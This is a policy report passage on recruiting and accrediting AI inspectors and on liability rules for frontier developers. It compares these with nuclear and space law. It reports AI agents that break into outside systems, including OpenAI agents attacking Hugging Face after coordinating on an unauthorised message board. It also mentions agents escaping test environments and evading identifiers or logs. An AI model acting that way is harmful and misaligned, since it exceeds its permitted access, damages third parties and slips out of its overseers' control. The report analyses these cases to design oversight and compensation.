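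Under its confidentiality rules, the IAEA classifies information by sensitivity, gives staff access only to what they need, and keeps the most sensitive data on computers with no internet connection. The last rule would be important for AI inspectors but awkward, because they could not paste a company's logs into a commercial chatbot for help interpreting them.

Inspectors also have to know the limits of their mandate. Suppose an agreement covers only the size of training runs, and an inspector reading a log comes across the name of a military customer. The inspector's own government would want the name, but passing it on would confirm fears about spying. Bustani told his recruits that "routine inspections are not a search for the guilty", though he also said they should not ignore deficiencies. Trainees could practise on cases like this one, with an instructor playing the company's lawyer.

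Much of what inspectors learn would stay useful for years, but knowledge of models and training methods would not. At the doubling time METR reported in November, models' time horizons would roughly triple during a six-month course. It therefore seems best to spend the initial course mostly on accounting, evidence and interviewing, and to teach the latest training methods in short refreshers. OPCW inspectors take a refresher every year, but AI inspectors would probably need one every three or four months.

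### Accrediting the person and the organisation

Qualification applies to a person and recognition to the body that employs them. Both are needed, because a skilled inspector may work for a firm that depends on one client, and a firm's independence doesn't ensure that the person it sends can read a training log.

The NRC qualifies individual inspectors through exams, supervised practice and a certificate from a senior official. It has had more trouble keeping qualifications current. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that the programme was "fundamentally robust" but that the agency had not clearly defined how inspectors should maintain their training. Cybersecurity is probably the NRC specialty closest to AI inspection. Another audit by the same office recommended a central system to track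 staff qualifications, and the agency agreed in January 2026. An AI inspector's certificate should expire, perhaps after a year, and a register should show the expiry date.

Treaty inspectors usually need the host country's acceptance too. Both the IAEA's agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention let a state refuse a particular inspector. A state can use this power to keep out suspected spies, but it could also use it to keep out the most capable inspectors.

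The main international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. Under it, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether an auditing firm is competent and impartial enough to certify these systems. The accredited firm then audits a developer against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate therefore means that a recognised firm found the developer's management processes adequate, but not that anyone tested whether its latest model could help build a weapon. An AI regulator could reuse this accreditation system, but it would need firms to audit developers against a much more technical standard.

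The British government has started with the assessors. In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, it plans a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. These could later support professional certification or a register. Starting with assessors is sensible while standards are immature, because a skilled assessor can notice problems that no standard lists yet. But a voluntary code can't stop a developer from hiring a bad assessor.

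The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can choose them from a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. Appointment gives the experts legal authority for a particular evaluation, which an ISO certificate or membership of a profession would not. Expertise and independence are hard to find together, because many of the people with the most recent experience work for AI providers or have only just left.

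### Two hundred inspectors for 20 sites

Continuous inspection takes a lot of people. Suppose an agreement puts two inspectors on duty at all hours at each of 20 sites. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. The 40 posts would therefore need about 200 inspectors.

2 inspectors × 20 sites × 5 people per post = 200 inspectors

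If nobody may stay longer than seven years, the inspectorate must replace at least

200 ÷ 7 = 28.6, or about 29 people a year.

An AI inspectorate would have to train 34 people a year if about 85 percent of them became inspectors, as in the OPCW's first course. The IAEA, which has around 385 inspectors, hires at most 25 in a typical year. If the AI inspectorate also hired 25 a year, it would take eight years to reach full strength. It could start faster if governments paid for the training and lent the teachers, since the OPCW trained 230 candidates in two courses in less than a year and a half.

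Seven years is also optimistic for people with such attractive alternatives. If the average inspector left after three years, the inspectorate would have to replace 67 a year. A third of its staff would then be in their first year, when IAEA inspectors still have a mentor.

The most effective way to reduce these numbers is to drop the night shift where it isn't needed. The NRC stations two resident inspectors at a typical nuclear plant, who mostly work ordinary hours. The same pattern at 20 AI sites would take about 40 people, plus some to cover absences. A large training run lasts weeks, so an inspector who arrives in the morning can usually still stop one that began at midnight. Inspectors would need to be there at night only if something could go badly wrong within hours, such as an agent escaping its test environment, or if nobody trusted the cameras and logs.

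Even the NRC struggles to fill its inspector posts. Seven of its resident inspector offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, according to the agency, though this was better than in earlier years. Since March 2026, it has adopted changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, would cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its report *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justified the changes partly by citing 25 years of safe operation under the existing system, a record that AI inspectors would not have.

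### Competing with industry pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior machine learning engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The best-paid inspector would earn about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of those engineers. The researchers also point out that arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private employers.

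Recruitment may still be possible despite the pay gap. The OPCW had nearly 19 applicants for each place on its second course, though probably few of them were earning salaries like these. Some AI engineers would probably take a pay cut, at least for a few years, for work they thought might prevent a disaster.

Raising pay would also cost less than it might seem, because not every inspector has to be a senior engineer. The OPCW's 2004 class included production technologists, munitions specialists, analytical chemists, and health and safety experts. Paying 200 AI inspectors $130,000 each would cost $26 million a year, before benefits and travel, and paying them all $500,000 would cost $100 million. If 40 were engineers on $500,000 and the rest earned $130,000, the total would be about $41 million, which is what the largest cloud companies are estimated to spend on capital roughly every 40 minutes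 in 2026.

The obstacle is more likely to be political. International organisations pay on common salary scales, and members might object to an inspector who earned more than the head of the organisation. A national regulator would face similar complaints from its other staff. Governments could avoid this with a separate scale for a few technical posts, but no public body will match an offer of $3 million.

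Secondment avoids some of the problem, because the inspector's usual employer keeps paying. An engineer could join for a year, bring current knowledge and return to the same job. The CTBTO's roster works a little like this. But seconded inspectors may stay loyal to whoever sent them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy, and the body that replaced the first inspectorate hired and trained its own staff. With AI, the divided loyalty could be to a company as well as a government. An engineer on loan from DeepSeek who spent a year reading OpenAI's code would take that knowledge back to DeepSeek. Secondment is therefore safer for teaching, designing tests and building tools than for inspecting a rival.

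### Seven years, then what?

In 2003 the OPCW began to enforce a seven-year limit on its staff's tenure, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a brain drain. The same limit would be worse for AI inspectors, because they would know from the start that they would need another job within seven years, and the companies they inspected would be the obvious employers. Inspectors nearing the limit might be reluctant to annoy one of those companies.

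A waiting period before inspectors can join a company they have inspected would reduce that temptation, and Brundage and colleagues recommend one for auditors. An unpaid wait would put off many good applicants, since a year away from frontier AI is a long time. The inspectorate could instead pay leavers while they wait. For 29 leavers a year on $130,000, a one-year wait would cost about $3.8 million, which seems well worth it. Enforcing the wait would be harder, because an American agency cannot easily stop a former inspector from taking a job in another country.

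The NRC's limit was also seven years until recently, but it applies to a resident inspector's time at one plant, not in the agency. This reduces the risk that inspectors become too friendly with the people they check, while keeping their experience in the agency. The drawback is that families have to move. Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the rule compelled inspectors to relocate at least every seven years. That September, the NRC raised the limit to ten years because it was having trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). The agency also widened the range of acceptable backgrounds and let inspectors telework full-time for up to three years at the end of a tour.

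An AI inspectorate should follow the NRC and drop the overall cap. It could move inspectors between companies every two or three years, which would be less disruptive where several developers have offices in the same city. If inspectors stayed for 15 years, the inspectorate would need to replace about 13 a year instead of 29. Those inspectors would also become the experienced colleagues that new inspectorates lack.

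### Software that reads the records

AI tools could reduce the number of inspectors needed, or at least the hours they spend on dull work. The IAEA has approved software that reviews surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and reports that it saves inspectors substantial time. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, recommends similar help with states' declarations, as long as people make the final judgement. It also suggests using AI in simulations so that inspectors can rehearse situations too dangerous to stage.

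How much time such a tool saves depends on how many entries it flags. Suppose a company's systems produce 10 million log entries a day and an inspector needs ten minutes to check each flagged entry. If the tool flags one entry in 100,000, the inspectors have 100 to check each day, which is about 17 hours of work, or a day's work for two people. If it flags one in 10,000, the checks take 21 people. A company that wanted to hide something could also fill its logs with harmless but unusual entries until the inspectors gave up or made the tool less sensitive.

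The tool also needs checking. The OPCW's advisers warn against relying too much on automated results, and say the organisation will need experts in data science and software to judge the tools it uses. An inspectorate would therefore still need the people industry pays so well, and the tools would replace junior staff more easily than senior staff. Using OpenAI's model to search OpenAI's records would also create an obvious conflict of interest. Inspectors could run models from two unrelated developers on the inspectorate's own computers, and regularly plant fake violations in the logs to see which ones the models miss.

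## How liability for frontier developers could be defined

An inspectorate can establish that a developer broke a rule, but it can't compensate anyone whom the developer's model has harmed. A court can, if a liability rule settles seven matters:

- who pays: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built a service on it, or the user who gave the instruction
- whether the victim must prove carelessness
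- which kinds of harm count
- how the victim proves that the AI system caused the harm
- whether there is a maximum sum
- whether the company must carry insurance
- who may bring the case

A bad choice about one part of a liability regime can make the other parts ineffective. For example, strict liability achieves little against a company with no money and no insurance, and even an insurance requirement is of little use if victims can never prove which system hurt them.

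### Texts in Congress and Europe

Four federal texts or negotiations in the United States deal with these choices, and Congress has passed none of them. The newest is a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A company whose systems an AI agent breaks into is usually a third party, since it did not choose the model or agree to any terms of use.

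The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Chris Murphy (D), covers only hacking. Hawley's office announced the bill on October 1, and Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two have introduced it. At a hearing the day before the announcement, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

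The AI LEAD Act, an older and broader bill, would treat AI systems much like other products. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

The fourth is the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions. The requirement would be a "duty of care", the idea that underlies negligence, but it would not compensate victims if only the government could enforce it.

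The European Union has gone furthest, with a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024 that makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

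| Text | Who could be liable | For what | Who could enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their agents | People harmed | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | Federal and state attorneys general | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; sometimes deployers | Harm from defective systems | Individuals; federal and state attorneys general | In committee |
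| Senate duty of care | Developers of the most advanced models | Failing to guard against catastrophic risks | Federal government | Talks on hold |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including AI developers; importers and others | Harm to individuals from defective products | Injured individuals | National laws due December 9, 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Providers and users of AI | Harm caused by fault | Anyone harmed | Withdrawn |

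### Developer, deployer or user?

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law to assign AI liability, but few precedents cover damage by rogue agents, and both the developer and the user shape what a model does (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

The Hawley-Murphy bill sets different liability standards for operators and developers of AI agents, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. This division seems sensible, because a developer can test for hacking ability and most users can't.

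Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can be liable if it modifies a system without authorisation or misuses it. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim may therefore still be able to sue the deployer.

Other American proposals differ on liability for misuse. The Fulcrum summarises a light-touch federal framework under which developers would not be liable for what third parties do with their tools, which is close to the protection Ball would give certified developers. By contrast, the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Criminal misuse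 of a capable model is often foreseeable, so under that draft a developer could not defend itself simply by blaming the criminal.

A company might also blame the model. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users know to check them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as the company's own expression. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two template bills for American states, both of which would bar a company from defending itself by saying that its model "acted on its own".

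Lawyers sometimes compare an AI agent to an employee, because employers generally pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. The article considers giving agents such duties. A statute that makes the developer directly responsible for the agent's acts would reach the same result with fewer new legal concepts.

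Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. The AI LEAD Act would require them to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, and would bar those that didn't from deploying their systems there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. That would make it easier to start a case, but the person named need not have any money to pay damages. Under the EU directive, a victim of a foreign manufacturer can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe, who may have some assets there.

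### How much must the victim prove?

Criminal liability requires the most proof. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a case under the present law. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

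The first company to suffer such an incident could fairly claim surprise. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that later ones cannot, because everyone now knows that agents do this. The argument is stronger for negligence than for criminal liability, because a company can know that some agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer.

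The Hawley-Murphy bill would close that gap by applying a "should have known" test to developers for both civil and criminal liability. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat would deter people whose company could never pay for a catastrophe, whereas damages alone cannot. But "should have known" is close to ordinary carelessness, which is a low standard for a crime. Engineers might respond by avoiding tests that could prove what they knew, so the bill would work better with a duty to test.

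Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on what the company knew. At least one American court has accepted this approach for AI. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a boy's suicide, let a claim over a chatbot's design proceed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the AI LEAD Act a victim could show either that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The second route matters for frontier models because there may be no known safer design. The bill does not define "manifestly unreasonable", so judges would have to decide what it means.

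Even then, proving a defect in a system with billions of weights is hard. NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, noted that people may not realise an AI system harmed them. The EU directive helps victims by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence and requiring the court to presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

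The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence, but where they keep it, a frontier developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed how its model would behave. If the argument succeeded, victims would bear the unforeseen risks, which are what worry people most about advanced AI.

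One of the model bills, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), avoids both problems by treating frontier development that leads to catastrophic harm as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting. The victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Ohm has also asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### Which harms, and how large a sum?

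The EU directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that an AI agent shuts down could not recover its costs under the directive, although an injured patient could. Earlier European law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, at no less than €70 million, but the revised directive removes that option.

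The institute's strict liability bill has the opposite gap, because it covers only catastrophes. Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that legislators may accept strict liability more readily if it is rare, and that the bill spares ordinary software companies, universities and users. But a developer whose agent causes a near miss would pay nothing under the bill, whereas Weil's proposal charges most heavily for near misses. The institute's second bill partly fills the gap by making developers liable for frontier models as products. Future of Life Institute (2026) would also authorise joint and several liability, so a victim could collect the full sum from any one of the responsible companies. The companies would then divide the cost according to what each contributed.

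Large developers can try to undo such a rule by contract, for example by requiring every customer to cover the developer's legal costs. Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a section on unfair limits to liability. Neither the Act nor the EU directive deals with compulsory insurance.

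The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit that begins after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier. That would cover the 2026 break-ins, but Barnes & Thornburg expects objections that this is unfair, because a company cannot prepare for a rule that does not exist yet.

### What nuclear law offers

Nuclear power has the most complete liability system for rare, enormous accidents. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers offered only about $60 million of coverage per reactor and equipment makers refused to risk their companies on one accident. Two international agreements followed, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963.

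Under the conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is the only party liable for an accident, even if it was not at fault. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims claim from the operator, not the valve's manufacturer. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security up to a set amount, and countries may cap its liability. Public money can pay for some of the harm beyond what the operator covers. Under the latest version of the Paris system, the operator covers at least €700 million, and governments bring the total to €1.5 billion.

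American law reaches a similar result by another route. Victims can sue anyone, but the operator's insurance pays whoever turns out to be liable. Each site has $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is

$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.166 billion) = about $16.3 billion.

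Liability stops there, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims need.

Strict liability under the American system also depends on an official decision. Operators lose the defence that they took reasonable care only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident serious enough to be an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it declined to do after Three Mile Island. An AI law that applied strict liability only after an official declared a catastrophe could likewise leave the first victims without that protection.

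Channelling liability to the developer suits AI in that there are few frontier developers, and victims would not have to work out whether the model, the software around it or the customer's settings caused the harm. But a nuclear operator controls its plant, whereas a developer does not control what customers connect its model to. If deployers were never liable, they would have less reason to be careful, and a hospital might give an agent access to equipment it should not use. The rules could instead let victims claim full compensation from the developer, which could then recover a share from a careless deployer.

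Compulsory insurance and a shared pool like the one for American nuclear plants both fit AI well. Every American reactor owner helps pay for a large accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. American operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. Frontier developers in a shared pool would have a similar reason to report a reckless rival.

The cap suits AI much less well, because Price-Anderson limited liability to persuade companies to build reactors, and AI companies need no such encouragement. A pool of $16.3 billion equals about 3 percent of the largest cloud companies' estimated capital spending in 2026 and would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Drafters could instead copy Germany, where reactor operators must hold €2.5 billion in financial security but have unlimited liability.

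Public money would still be needed after a catastrophe. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima plant to have ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the company could pay only with the government's help. A government that expects to help compensate victims has good reason to charge developers for the risk beforehand.

Nuclear law also relies on conditions that AI lacks. A reactor stays in one place, and instruments can trace radioactive material back to it. It cannot start without a licence, and inspectors visit it regularly. Liability rules cover the cost of accidents, but preventing them is mainly the regulators' job.

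### When one country's developer harms another

After Chernobyl, other countries could not claim compensation under the nuclear liability conventions because the Soviet Union had joined neither. West Germany, for example, compensated its own farmers. The same could happen with AI if a developer's home state does not join a liability treaty. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own wrongful acts and for failing to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from its territory. It is not liable merely because a private company causes harm, so Australia would have no automatic claim against the United States government for the Medicare breach.

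Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless and even if a private company built and launched it. For damage in space, the victim has to prove fault. People on the ground get stronger protection because they cannot avoid the danger. The convention does not cap compensation, and the injured state can claim on behalf of its citizens without first going to the launching state's courts.

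The convention's one real test began in January 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed about C$6 million, and received C$3 million from the Soviet Union in 1981. If two states can't settle a claim, a commission can decide it, but its decision binds them only if both agreed to that beforehand.

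An AI treaty modelled on space liability rules could make a developer's home state liable for break-ins that the developer's AI agents commit abroad. If OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems in Australia, Australia could claim compensation from the United States without proving that OpenAI had been careless. The US government would therefore have a strong reason to supervise OpenAI and require it to buy insurance, as it already does with companies that launch rockets.

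The drafters would have to decide which state counts as the home state. The space convention counts a state as responsible if it launches an object, pays for the launch, or has territory or a facility that the launch uses. If several states qualify, each is liable for the full sum. By analogy, if an American company ran an agent in a Norwegian data centre, both the United States and Norway could be liable. Norway might then refuse to host data centres unless the company promised to repay any compensation Norway had to pay.

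The convention's definition of damage would also need changing. It covers injury and damage to property, but an agent that copies confidential files may cause neither. An AI treaty would have to list the costs of investigating a breach and rebuilding systems as damage. A state with a large lead in AI would expect to pay compensation more often than it received it, so the United States would be slow to sign.

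### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell it, and in 2026 ordinary business insurers moved away from covering AI. In January, standard wording came into use that lets American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so a company has to read its policy to know whether it is covered. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

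Specialist insurance for AI risks exists, but the cover is small. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy for chatbot errors in 2025. Press reports that year put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at no more than $300 million. That would pay for many ordinary lawsuits, but it is 3 percent of the $10 billion that Weil gave as the size of the largest available policy.

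Insurers hesitate mainly because many customers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is

10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $100 million.

If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, and an insurer can easily plan for that. If all 10,000 companies rely on one model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would have to hold large reserves for that year and charge for doing so.

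Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, because one attack could hit thousands of customers. If AI insurance develops in the same way, policies will cover common and moderate losses but exclude the catastrophes that a law on frontier AI would mainly address.

Unsettled law also makes insurance harder to price, because an insurer can't estimate what a developer will owe if courts haven't decided whether developers or deployers pay. A clear statute would probably enlarge the insurance market, even if it made developers liable more often. A legislature could also start with the cover insurers can provide and require developers to pay into a shared fund for larger losses.

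### One break-in under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, a marketing firm asks an AI agent to find the cheapest online photo storage. The agent breaks into a storage company's systems to look for unpublished discounts and corrupts the files of 10,000 families. The storage company loses $3 million in repairs and lost business. Each family spends $200 to recover its photographs, for a total of $2 million. The marketing firm rented the agent from a deployer, which had built it on a frontier developer's model.

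Under existing American law, the storage company would probably sue for negligence. The marketing firm asked an ordinary question and was hardly careless. The storage company would have to identify a precaution that the deployer or developer should have taken, such as blocking the agent from systems it had no password for, and show that this precaution would have stopped the break-in. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers, so even if the company won, it might not be compensated for lost business. It could receive $3 million, less or nothing after years in court.

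Under the EU directive, the families are in a much better position than the company because they are individuals and their photographs are private data. They would argue that an agent that breaks into computers after a harmless request is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. A judge could order the developer and deployer to hand over the agent's records, and both could be liable for the full $2 million. The storage company could claim nothing under the directive because it is a business. It would have to sue under national fault-based law, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made that case easier to prove.

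The third regime follows the nuclear conventions, except that the developer can recover money from others. The families and the company claim from the developer, whose insurer pays all $5 million. They do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the deployer had switched off a safeguard, the developer could then recover part of the money from the deployer. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would not cover this case, because it applies only to catastrophes and $5 million of damage is too small to count as one.

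A small change to the facts would affect the second regime most. If the developer had been testing the agent on its own computers, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face break-in, the product might never have reached the European market, which is a defence under the directive. A liability definition for frontier developers should therefore cover a model from the moment it can act on outside systems, whether or not it is for sale.

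### Which agent did it?

Under each of these regimes, the storage company first has to know whose agent it was. Its records would show network addresses and commands, but an address might belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, or to another hacked computer that the agent used on the way.

Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was fairly easy to assign because OpenAI came forward. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 carried out the attack. One company ran them all, so nobody had to work out which agent took which step. But agents from different companies increasingly work together, and if the 700 had come from three developers, each developer could have blamed the other two.

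Courts have dealt with similar cases, in which it was unclear which defendant had caused the harm. In a 1948 California Supreme Court case, two hunters had carelessly fired toward a man, and he was hit in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his, and neither could. In 1980 the same court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could trace individual pills.

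The hunters' rule would suit cases where a small group of agents worked together and every developer had been careless. Dividing liability by market share would suit agents badly. The drug manufacturers had all sold the same drug, but one company's agents may be much better controlled than another's, and a careful developer would pay the most if it had the most customers.

Better records would help more than either rule. Researchers have proposed that each agent carry an identifier linked to its developer, deployer and user. Websites could block agents without one. States already do something similar with the satellites they launch, registering them so that others can find out whose they are. But an agent breaking into a system may not show its identifier, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove the identifier. Identifiers would therefore work best for agents that normally follow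 the rules and occasionally go wrong, like the one in the example.

The developer's or deployer's own logs are harder for an agent to avoid, provided it cannot edit them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A liability law could add that if a company fails to preserve these records, the court will presume its agent was responsible.

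That presumption would not help a victim who never finds out which company to ask. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI checked its own records. A developer that can be sued over incidents it finds, but faces no penalty for missing them, has a reason not to look. The law would have to require regular searches and make the penalty for skipping them larger than the damages a developer might owe for what a search finds.
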